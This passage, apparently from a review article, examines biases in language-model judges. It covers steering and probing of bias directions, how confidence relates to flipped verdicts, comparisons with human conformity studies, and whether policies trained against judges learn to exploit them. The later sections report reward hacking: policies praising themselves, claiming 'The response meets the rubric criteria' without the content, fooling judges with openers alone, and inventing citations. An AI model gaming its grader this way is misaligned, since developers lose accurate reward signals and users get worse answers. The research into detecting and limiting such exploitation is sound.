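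Adding the direction moved scores about twice as far as the written cue did, so it exaggerates the bias. Subtracting the direction removed a little more than half of the effect, which falls short of the "near-baseline" scoring that Xu and colleagues describe.

Because a strong enough push in any direction might disturb a score, the researchers repeated the test with random directions at the same layers and $\alpha$. The scores moved at most a tenth as far. A different cue's direction had 40 to 50% of the effect of the matching cue's direction, so the directions seem to be partly shared between cues and partly specific to each.

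The part the directions share may have little to do with the cues. The researchers estimated the directions from answers whose scores had fallen, so each direction may partly represent low scores in general. Comparing them with random directions can't rule this out, because a direction that represented only low scores would also work much better than a random one. But low scores can't be the whole explanation, because the other cues' directions didn't work as well as the right one. It would help to know whether subtracting the direction also raises the scores of answers with real mistakes. If it does, the correction would hide those mistakes as well as reduce the bias.

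A direction that reliably moves scores may not be the one through which a cue normally acts. Xu and colleagues claim only that a push along the direction is enough to change a score, and they name path patching and causal tracing as ways to test whether the cue normally acts through it. These methods copy internal values from a run with the cue into a run without it, one component at a time, to find which components carry the effect. The part of the effect that remained after subtracting the direction could take another route through the model, or the estimated direction could be imprecise.

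### Predicting which scores will fall

Xu and colleagues also used the bias directions to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Their predictor measures how far the hidden state lies along these directions in each layer. They trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on three others, which cover graduate-level science, social reasoning and social stereotypes.

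The usual measure for such predictors is the AUC, the probability that an answer whose score fell gets a higher predicted risk than one whose score didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. The predictor reached 0.82 on the unseen benchmarks and 0.85 on familiar ones, while a language model that only read the text reached about 0.63. A more complex predictor did better during development (0.93) but worse on the unseen benchmarks (0.75).

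The comparison with the text reader isn't quite fair, because the predictor was trained on this judge's earlier failures and the text reader was not. A text classifier trained on the same failures would show how much the hidden state itself contributes.

Detecting the cue was much easier than predicting its effect. Hidden states with and without a negative cue could be told apart with an AUC of about 0.97, including cases in which the score stayed the same. A cue can therefore leave traces in the judge's hidden states without changing its score, much as Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity labels that hardly affected its choices. Such traces aren't enough to show that a judge is biased.

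### How much a confident verdict is worth

Looking at hidden states requires access to the model's internals, but anyone using a typed decision model can see its probabilities. Cues mostly flip the verdicts these models are unsure of. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, each additional 0.1 of probability halved the odds of a flip, with similar results for all eight models.

The two exceptions were both changes to the better answer. An emotional tone flipped about half of the verdicts given with a probability above 0.9, and an invented citation flipped 14% of them. The probability describes how clearly one answer beats the other as written, not whether the verdict would stay the same if one of them changed. For example, an emotional rewrite can remove the clearer presentation that made the better answer win.

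Good calibration doesn't protect a judge from bias either. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. On the preference pairs, D1 was the best calibrated of the eight models and Solar Decide the worst, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 67%. Averaged over all tests, cues changed about 12 in 100 of D1's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 8 in 100 of Solar Decide's. Across the eight models, calibration and bias had no consistent relationship.

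A low probability can still serve as a warning. Apart from the two exceptions, verdicts with a probability below 0.7 made up about a quarter of all verdicts but three fifths of those that flipped, so a team could send them to a second judge. But that judge would be less reliable than usual on these prompts. When a cue flipped a typed decision model's verdict, it also flipped a 2026 language model's verdict in 27% of cases, compared with 10% when the typed decision model's verdict stayed the same.

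These figures use the probability from before the cue appeared, but a team that receives an answer with the cue already in it sees only the probability afterwards. Suppose a model gives the better answer a probability of 0.55, and a claimed majority of 90% then lowers it by 0.13, the median effect. The model now gives the worse answer a probability of 0.58, so the team would still send the verdict to a second judge. With Clef, claimed majorities moved the probability by 0.26 on average. A drop of that size would leave the worse answer at 0.71, and the verdict would no longer look uncertain.

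## Whether model judges share human biases

Most names for biases in model judges come from experiments on people. If model judges follow a claimed majority for the same reasons that people follow a crowd, psychology should help predict what sways them and which remedies work. But researchers have to test them from scratch if the two effects share only a name.

### The human experiments

Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he asked groups of male students to match a line with one of three others and call out their answers in turn. All but one student in each group were working with him, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The real subjects, who spoke second to last, made errors on 36.8% of those trials, compared with 0.7% for people who judged the lines without hearing a group. About a quarter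 of the 123 subjects never gave in, and Asch warned against treating social influence as mere submission.

The result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They also cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith in which 44 close replications had an average error rate of 25%.

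People may conform because they want to fit in (normative influence) or because they take other people's answers as evidence (informational influence). *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* describes how researchers separate the two by comparing public answers with private ones. Someone who agrees with the group only in public probably hasn't changed their mind.

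Authority bias brings to mind Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), in which he told 40 men to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but most of the men believed they were real, and 26 continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Psychology students had predicted that about 1% would. The rate depends heavily on the set-up, though. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6% of 740 people obeyed to the end.

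Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed in Milgram's experiments. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) defends Milgram's view that people stop feeling responsible when they act for an authority. It also reviews the idea that people obeyed because they feared a confrontation with the experimenter. In versions where people could stop without a confrontation, an average of only 11% went to the end, compared with 55% in the others. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that Milgram reported his results selectively and that later readers exaggerated their importance.

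In 1950, the economist Harvey Leibenstein used the term "bandwagon effect" to describe people wanting a product because others are buying it. In an experiment summarised by Franzen and Mader, Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions. This is the closest human counterpart to giving a model judge a note about what most people believe. Paying participants for correct answers made them choose the popular answer more often, which suggests that they were using popularity as evidence.

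The affect heuristic is people's tendency to see things they like as both safer and more beneficial. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* credits Alhakami and Slovic with linking this pattern to feelings, and Finucane and co-authors with naming it. The effect is modest, with an average correlation between perceived risk and benefit of −0.12 in Finucane's study, according to *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*.

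Irrelevant details can also weaken people's judgments, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) called the dilution effect. People made less extreme predictions about a person when the researchers added uninformative facts to informative ones.

### People and models on the same judging task

CoBBLEr compares model judges directly with people. Koo and colleagues recruited 75 crowd workers for each bias and had each worker compare 15 pairs of answers twice. In the bandwagon test, workers read a note that most people preferred one answer, and the second time the note named the other. The workers' choices were biased in 47% of pairs, compared with 81% for the model Vicuna. In the distraction test, which added an irrelevant remark, the figures were 35% and 78%.

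The meaning of the 47% figure depends on the scoring, which Koo and colleagues don't fully explain. If a pair counts as biased when the worker chooses the answer named in the note both times, a worker who ignores the note and sticks to one answer scores 0%, because the note names a different answer each time. A worker who guesses scores 25% on average. Under this scoring, people followed the claimed majority quite often, but guessing could account for much of the 35% for irrelevant remarks.

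Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) used this scoring in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* when they reran CoBBLEr on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If Koo and colleagues also used it, GPT-4's 0% with both kinds of note is a perfect score, and Mistral's 2% with irrelevant remarks is nearly perfect rather than a sign that it avoided the named answer. Missing verdicts can't explain GPT-4's 0%, because it returned a usable verdict 99% of the time.

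Koo and colleagues conclude that people were less biased than the models. People showed less bias than 11 of the 16 models when the prompt claimed that a majority preferred one answer. But nine models showed less bias than people when the prompt included irrelevant remarks. Several of those nine returned few usable verdicts. The printed comparison with people includes only one model, Vicuna, which was among the three most easily distracted.

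Nobody seems to have repeated the human study with newer judges. The new models in the rerun of CALM probably resist a claimed majority better than the crowd workers did, although the two studies used different measures.

Sumita and colleagues also tested two remedies from crowdsourcing. Reminding the model of the bias helped. Asking it to answer as most people would, which can reduce bias in crowd workers, raised GPT-3.5's bandwagon score from 52% to 96%. But the researchers asked for the majority's answer and also told the model what the majority believed, so a model that chose the popular answer was following instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence of a deep difference between people and models.

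### Psychology experiments on language models

Researchers began giving language models psychological tests before model judges became common. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) looked for errors resembling human biases in GPT-3 and in Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs. They found, for example, that Codex adjusted its programs towards a wrong solution placed in the prompt, much as people adjust estimates towards an arbitrary number. Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 classic problems from cognitive psychology. It often did as well as people or better, but small changes to a problem could make its answers badly wrong.

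Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared models before and after fine-tuning. One of their tests was for the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average. A typical item offers \$3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of \$4,000. A control item makes both options risky. The bias score is the difference between the two conditions in how often the model chooses the target option, here the \$3,000:

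$$B = P(\text{target} \mid \text{treatment}) - P(\text{target} \mid \text{control}).$$

GPT-3 scored 0.00 before fine-tuning. A version trained to follow instructions scored 0.24, and one also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Instruction training raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.03 to 0.29.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model reasons well, because a model that chooses at random also scores zero. The researchers read the fine-tuned models' written answers, but for the other models, which tended to ask further questions instead of answering, they compared the probabilities of candidate answers. So part of the increase may come from models learning to do the task at all.

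*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, has the largest test set here, with 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases, all about decisions by managers. Every test pairs a neutral version of a decision with one that includes the element expected to cause the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the human direction. The 20 models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

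Bandwagon scores averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Capable models did not reliably score lower, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.71. Some of the models' biases were the opposite of people's. The models scored −0.42 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and −0.69 for the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling winning shares and keeping losing ones.

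GPT-4o had one of the highest scores for the bandwagon effect in these tests, at 0.66. But when it judged pairs of answers in the rerun of CALM, a claimed majority changed only 3 in 100 verdicts beyond chance. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a bias in one task doesn't predict the same bias in another. If so, a developer can't use a general psychological test to choose a judge.

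Studies from 2026 have moved towards social settings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions about common misconceptions with or without first seeing peers' answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' endorsement of false claims was 0.14 without peers, 0.26 when all the peers were wrong, and 0.40 when those peers were also labelled as authorities. When only some of the peers were wrong, the label made no difference. People also conform more to unanimous groups, as *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) notes in its review of the human research.

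But model biases don't match human ones in every respect. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a Bosnian replication of Asch's experiment in which people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* found that language models gave more weight to human experts than to other language models, although other models are arguably their closest equivalent to an in-group.

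### From the same behaviour to the same cause

The argument that human and model biases have the same cause has three premises: people and models respond to a cue in the same way, the tests measure the same thing in both, and the same behaviour is best explained by the same cause. Each premise is doubtful for model judges.

The responses often differ, as the table shows.

| Human finding | What people tend to do | What judges of 2026 tend to do |
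|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon effect | Move towards the majority | Move slightly towards it |
| Obedience to authority | Follow an authority's orders | Often follow an expert's verdict, but mark down invented citations |
| Affect heuristic | See more benefit and less risk in what they like | Mark down emotional answers, even cheerful ones |
| Dilution effect | Make less extreme judgments | Hardly react to irrelevant remarks |

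Cheerful answers lose with model judges, though less often than sad, angry or fearful ones. The affect heuristic doesn't explain this, because it predicts that cheerful answers would gain by creating a pleasant feeling. The evaluation format also seems to matter more for models than for people. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found that the link between perceived risk and benefit was stable whether people evaluated things together or separately. Tone swayed model judges far more in comparisons than in single scores, though different studies tested the two formats.

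The results for the typed decision models in the rerun of CALM don't fit the dilution effect. A remark about food slightly lowered the probability that the judge gave the named assistant's answer, whether that answer was the better or the worse one. If the remark had diluted the evidence, it should have moved the judge's probabilities towards 50%, which would have lowered the probability of the named assistant's answer when it was better and raised it when it was worse.

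The human and model tests also differ in what they measure. Asch's subjects could see the right answer but had to contradict a room full of people to give it. A model judge told that a majority prefers one answer often faces a close decision and contradicts nobody in person. Milgram's experimenter gave orders, while a model judge is only shown a citation or an expert's opinion, so obedience in Milgram's sense is closer to a model carrying out a harmful instruction than to a judge trusting a professor. If people obeyed mainly to avoid a confrontation, that reason doesn't apply to a judge reading a note from an absent expert.

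Model judges and people may behave alike for different reasons. Model judges change close verdicts more often than clear ones, and people seem to rely more on others when a task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which people identified suspects after hearing two others give wrong answers. Paying people for accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. But a system that weighed evidence sensibly would also rely more on others when unsure, so the similarity may come from the problem rather than a shared mental process.

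A stronger test would show a judge other judges' verdicts and tell it either that those judges will see its verdict or that nobody will. This should make no difference if the judge uses the other verdicts only as evidence. If it conforms more when told the others will see, it behaves like a person under social pressure, though it might have learned that pattern from text about people, without anything like embarrassment.

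### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

A model could pick up human biases by imitation during pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text mostly written by people. Fine-tuning could add more, because instruction data include people's decisions and arguments, and a model trained on human preferences may learn the raters' biases.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on bias. They fine-tuned both OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in every model and checked whether models were more alike when they shared pretraining or when they shared instruction data.

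Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The researchers compared groupings of the models using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how clearly groups separate. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

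All of these scores are close to zero, however, so even the groups based on pretraining overlap a lot. When the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario instead of using one score per bias, the gap narrowed to 0.066 against 0.034, and the grouping by instruction data also became statistically significant. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the effect of "pretraining" includes those differences as well as the text. Llama 2 and Mistral are a useful check because the tested versions both have 7 billion parameters.

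One test found opposite biases in two models that had both learned from human text, which is a problem for the idea that models simply imitate people. The test measured belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50, the same direction as humans, while fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32, the opposite direction. Most versions kept the direction of their original model's bias when the researchers swapped the instruction data.

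The results from 2023 and 2025 are compatible. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 scored only 0.04 and −0.03 on the same test. Pretraining may largely determine which biases a model can show, and fine-tuning may then make them visible. Neither study isolates the effect of preference training well. The best evidence is that the certainty effect rose from 0.24 to 0.67 after GPT-3's successor learned from human feedback, but one form of belief bias barely changed between the same two models (0.19 and 0.21).

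Models may also have memorised the famous experiments and their typical results. *Instructed to Bias* and the test set by Malberg and colleagues use newly generated items, so models can't just be repeating stored answers, though they may still recognise the type of problem. Recognition could make a model look less biased. CALM's sentence about 90% of people has been public since 2024, and newer judges may have learned that it belongs to a bias test. Rewriting the claim in unfamiliar words would show how much of their resistance depends on recognising the sentence.

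Some apparent biases may only reflect sensitivity to wording or chance in training. In the 2025 experiment, the same model and data sometimes produced a bias score near zero with one random seed and a much higher score with another. Sensitivity to added text may be why remarks about food sway most judges a little, but it can't explain the much larger effect of claimed majorities on typed decision models, so the content of those claims must matter. A plausible explanation is that the models learned from text in which people treat popularity as evidence.

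### What happened to compassion fade

In psychology, compassion fade means that people feel less compassion, or help less, as the number of people in need grows. One hungry child may attract more help than a large group of hungry children.

CoBBLEr uses the name "compassion fade" for a change of verdict when real model names replace neutral labels. Koo and colleagues say that they modified the definition, which no longer involves compassion or the number of people in need. They didn't run this test on the crowd workers because they thought model names were unlikely to affect them, so there is no human result for comparison.

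The borrowed name has since caused confusion. Sumita and colleagues give the psychological definition, then write that language models, like humans, behave differently depending on whether names are anonymous. Their only source for this claim is CoBBLEr, which measured the effect only in models.

A plainer name, such as "model-name effect", would avoid the false parallel and make it easier to see what the test lacks. Koo and colleagues admit that real model names may have had the same effect as random ones. To find out whether judges react to a model's reputation, researchers would need a third version of each comparison, with invented but realistic model names.

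## Whether models trained against a judge learn these cues

A judge's bias can do more harm in training than in evaluation, because the policy may learn to exploit it. Researchers call this reward hacking: the policy's reward rises while its answers get no better at the task, or get worse. The argument that training will make a particular cue more common has four premises:

1. The judge rewards the cue.
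2. The policy can write the cue.
3. The policy writes it often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.
4. Nothing else in training punishes the cue enough to cancel the reward.

In at least one experiment with a real judge, all four conditions held, and the policy learned to praise its own answers instead of answering the question. There is no direct evidence that models trained against a judge learn to invent references or use phrases such as "experts agree".

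Cues can get into answers by several routes. *Can You Trick the Grader?* added persuasive remarks to finished solutions, which shows what a model being trained could gain from such remarks but not that it would learn to write them. In selection, a model writes several answers and a judge picks one, which changes the answers users see but not the model. In reinforcement learning, the judge's rewards change the model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can teach a cue without any judge if the examples contain it.

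### Which cues a policy can write

| Cue | Who can write it | Cost to the policy | How judges have responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Policy | One line | 2026 judges punish it |
| Real citation that supports the claim | Policy, if it knows or can find the source | A search, or the risk of a mistake | Untested |
| "Experts agree" or "most people think" | Policy, or whoever assembles the judge's prompt | One sentence | Mixed, and mostly tested outside the answer |
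| Emotional tone | Policy | Often some clarity | 2026 judges punish it |
| Plausible detail | Policy | A longer answer | Many judges accept more wrong answers |
| Claim of quality or correctness | Policy | A few words | Older judges often reward it |
| Reviewer's note or another judge's verdict | Whoever assembles the judge's prompt | Usually out of reach | Judges often follow it |

A policy can influence the notes in the last row only if a system copies the policy's text into the judge's instructions. For example, a coding agent's progress log might end with "all tests passed", and the judge might read that as a report from someone other than the agent.

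Even small models can write most cues on request. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to produce four features. It produced certain words in 100% of trials, phrases of blessing in 99%, praise for its own answer in 95% and a strict format in 66%.

### What current judges would teach

The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested choose an answer less often when it contains an invented citation or has an emotional tone. The first premise therefore fails for these two cues, and training on such verdicts should make the cues rarer. This prediction comes from tests on finished answers, since nobody seems to have trained a model against these judges and counted its citations.

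The penalty might teach a policy to drop real sources along with invented ones, and also to invent more convincing ones. Some of the citations in those tests were absurd, and a policy that tries thousands of references could find a style that the judge doesn't penalize.

Developers also don't always train with the newest or strongest judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that weak judges remain a common choice because strong ones cost much more to run. A bias that has disappeared from the best judges of 2026 may therefore still affect new models trained against weaker ones.

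### How much a small bonus matters

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained policy, $r$ the reward and $B$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - B\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. The best policy under this objective gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

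$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/B}.$$

It keeps the starting model's answers but shifts probability exponentially towards those with high rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this result to work out when training amplifies an unwanted behaviour.

Suppose the judge adds a constant bonus $b$ to every answer with a cue, and answers with and without the cue are otherwise equally good. The weight of each answer with the cue then grows by a factor of $e^{b/B}$. If a share $p$ of answers had the cue before training, the share $p'$ afterwards satisfies

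$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{b/B}.$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $B = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds that an answer contains the cue by $e^2$, or about 7.4. For a cue that appeared in 5% of answers, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.39, which raises its share to about 28%. The factor depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $B$. Halving $B$ raises the share to 74%. If $B$ stays at 0.1 and the judge subtracts 0.2 for the cue instead of adding it, the share falls to 0.7%.

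In this calculation, a cue's share can rise even if the cue never changes the judge's verdict. For example, if the reward were a typed decision model's probability and a cue raised it by 0.1 on every prompt, the cue's share would rise from 5% to about 12.5% with $B = 0.1$.

The formula gives the end point of training, not how quickly training reaches it. It is also only a rough guide for algorithms that rescale rewards within each group of answers, because rescaling can enlarge a small bonus.

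Answers with the cue may also be better or worse in other ways. If $q$ is the rest of the reward, the odds grow by

$$e^{b/B}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{q/B}\mid \text{cue}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{q/B}\mid \text{no cue}]}.$$

If a cue appears mainly in bad answers, training favors it only when the judge's bonus for the cue is larger than the reward those answers lose for being bad. If they would otherwise score 0.2 less than answers without the cue, a bonus of 0.2 only makes the scores equal, so training doesn't favor the cue. A cue that appears mainly in good answers can become more common even if the judge gives no bonus for it.

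### Rare cues spread late or not at all

Training can reward a cue only if the policy sometimes writes answers that contain it. Suppose the policy writes a group of eight answers for each prompt. If 5% of its answers have the cue, about a third of the groups contain at least one answer with it. If only one answer in a thousand has the cue, fewer than 1% of groups do, and the rest offer no comparison between answers with and without it.

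Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding a preference to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions. One judge scored each answer, and a second added 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature, so the researchers could track the model's ordinary score separately from the bonus.

The table shows the training step at which exploitation began, defined as the point where both the bonus and the feature had become common. The odds ratio in brackets covers the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

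| Planted preference | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 (1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | Step 68 (1.02) |
| Strict format | Step 301 (0.86) | Never |
| Self-praise | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) |

Within each set of tasks, the models first learned the features that went with good answers, as the formula would suggest. The researchers suspect that the two features the models never learned were too rare. A blessing fits more naturally at the end of a reply to a patient than in a formatting exercise. The pattern is only suggestive, because there were just six successful runs.

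Self-praise took the longest to appear but reduced performance the most. On the health benchmark, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4 and the model scored 42.8 before any training. The reward included the ordinary score throughout, but the policy gained more from the bonus than it lost on that score.

These experiments satisfy the first premise by design, with a bonus of 0.5 that is far larger than most of the shifts that cues cause in real judges. The researchers also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and policies still took longer to learn features that went with bad answers. The results show that policies can find and exploit a strong preference, but not how strong real judges' preferences are.

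### Claims of compliance in place of content

In another experiment, with no planted bias, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. For each question, the judge had a rubric of weighted criteria and marked each criterion as met or not met without explaining why. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5 models learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and had been told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric.

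After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers as referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One question called for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy's answer contained statements that it presented the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and it ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. An answer with actual formulas, from a differently trained policy, scored 0.648.

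The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for such claims alone. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the flagged answers lost about 0.57 each on average. This is strong evidence that the policy had learned to write such claims because the judge accepted them.

The comparison policy had the same reinforcement learning with the same judge, but only 1.7% of its answers contained such phrases. In its first stage of training, it wrote its own answers while the larger model supplied probabilities for each next word, and it never imitated the larger model's complete answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the first policy learned to claim compliance by imitating the larger model's answers, and that the judge's rewards then made these claims more frequent.

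If they are right, a judge's bias may have little effect until something else puts the cue into the policy's answers. But the two starting points also differ in other ways, such as the comparison policy's more varied output. Changing the examples also doesn't remove the judge's weakness. In another run, the larger model had no explicit instruction to maximise the score, and the policy learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

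A policy may earn rewards without even claiming that its answer is good. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them although it had a reference solution for comparison. An opener works much like a claim of quality because it implies that a solution follows, even when none does.

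### Whether anything else punishes the cue

A stronger judge is the most obvious safeguard. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether the policy deserved the credit it had newly earned on individual rubric criteria. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

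With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on a separate health benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The weak judge's mistakes were mostly careless reading. For example, it gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or for a point the answer only implied. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training. So the policy produced more answers that the judge misread, but this isn't evidence that the policy learned to use citations, consensus phrases or any other particular cue.

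Even a strong judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in this part of the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original's on 78.4%. Ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while those for factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

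This is the best evidence that training can encourage excessive detail. Some of the preference for the original model may be a bias, since newer judges tend to mark down padded answers. That bias wouldn't explain the lower ratings for factual correctness unless it affected those ratings too. The survey also points out that a policy can meet a safety criterion by adding a stock line telling the reader to see a doctor.

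Occasional checks can cancel the bonus a judge gives for invented references if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an invented reference adds 0.2 to an answer's score, but someone looks up the references in a share $c$ of answers and subtracts 1 for an invented one. The expected bonus is then $0.2 - c$. Checking one answer in ten halves it, and checking one in five removes it. This calculation holds only if the checks catch every invented reference and don't penalize real ones.

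Developers can also change the judge. In their final evaluation, Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini quote supporting text for each criterion about content, then checked that the quotation was in the answer. If developers did this during training, empty claims could earn less reward. The balanced training in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* might also make judges harder to exploit, but nobody seems to have used the resulting model to supply rewards.

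Finally, developers can watch for a cue as it spreads. In the experiments with planted preferences, an AI agent that compared early and late answers detected the problem in all six runs in which it arose. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed it in three of those runs.

### Invented references

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compares the citations that models give at different stages of training. It covers two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of OLMo 2, each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation (training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer) and in its final version. Every version answered the same 900 questions under four prompts. The table shows the average number of citations per answer.

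| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Preference optimisation | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Final version | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

Invented citations increased in a similar pattern. The odds that an answer contained one were 10 times as high as the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times as high after preference optimisation, and still 17 times as high after the final stage. Most of the increase therefore came before training used any preferences or rewards.

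Preference optimisation may have increased citation, since the models cited between a half and three quarters more after it. The increase could reflect a preference for answers that look well sourced, or for longer or more obedient ones. The final stage added almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about judges because, for the two Llama models, that stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such rewards normally come from checking a result rather than from a judge's opinion of the whole answer.

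Prompting alone had a large effect. In the fine-tuned models, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations, but only to 45% when it asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The models' weights were the same throughout, so this difference shows how readily these models comply with a request they can't fulfil honestly.

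The study also built a simple evaluator that saw only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It rated the final version of OLMo 2 above the base model in 86% of pairs. A judge that relies on such features could therefore reward invented references, but the 2026 judges in the rerun of CALM did the opposite. The study answers the question in its title with "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward is the cause.

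### Consensus phrases and expert claims

The closest evidence on whether models learn phrases such as "experts agree" comes from models deliberately trained to persuade. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had models argue for false statements, such as that a writer had worked in Paris instead of Munich. They prompted each model to use eleven strategies, including appeals to authority and to what others believe. They then used preference optimisation to favour messages that had convinced a listening model over those that had failed.

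After training, the models wrote 1,919 new messages without any instruction about strategy, and GPT-4o classified them.

| Model | Appeals to authority: before → after | Appeals to consensus: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 119 → 131 | 21 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 120 → 128 | 18 → 36 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 202 → 223 | 11 → 54 |

The increases in appeals to authority could be due to chance. Falcon's fivefold increase in appeals to consensus is too large to be chance, though they still made up less than 3% of its messages. Before training, prompted appeals to consensus had worked better than unprompted messages for Falcon (71% against 68% success) and worse for Llama (21% against 29%). After training, Falcon used the strategy more often and Llama used it less, as the first premise would lead us to expect.

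This experiment differs from ordinary training with a judge. The listener decided whether to believe a statement instead of grading an answer, and the training pairs contained the strategies because the researchers had asked for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a policy would learn to use consensus phrases by itself.

### Optimising for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to please a simulated audience, which was in effect a panel of model judges. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. The models then learned to imitate the winning versions through supervised fine-tuning.

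The table shows the share of messages in which GPT-4o found a problem before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
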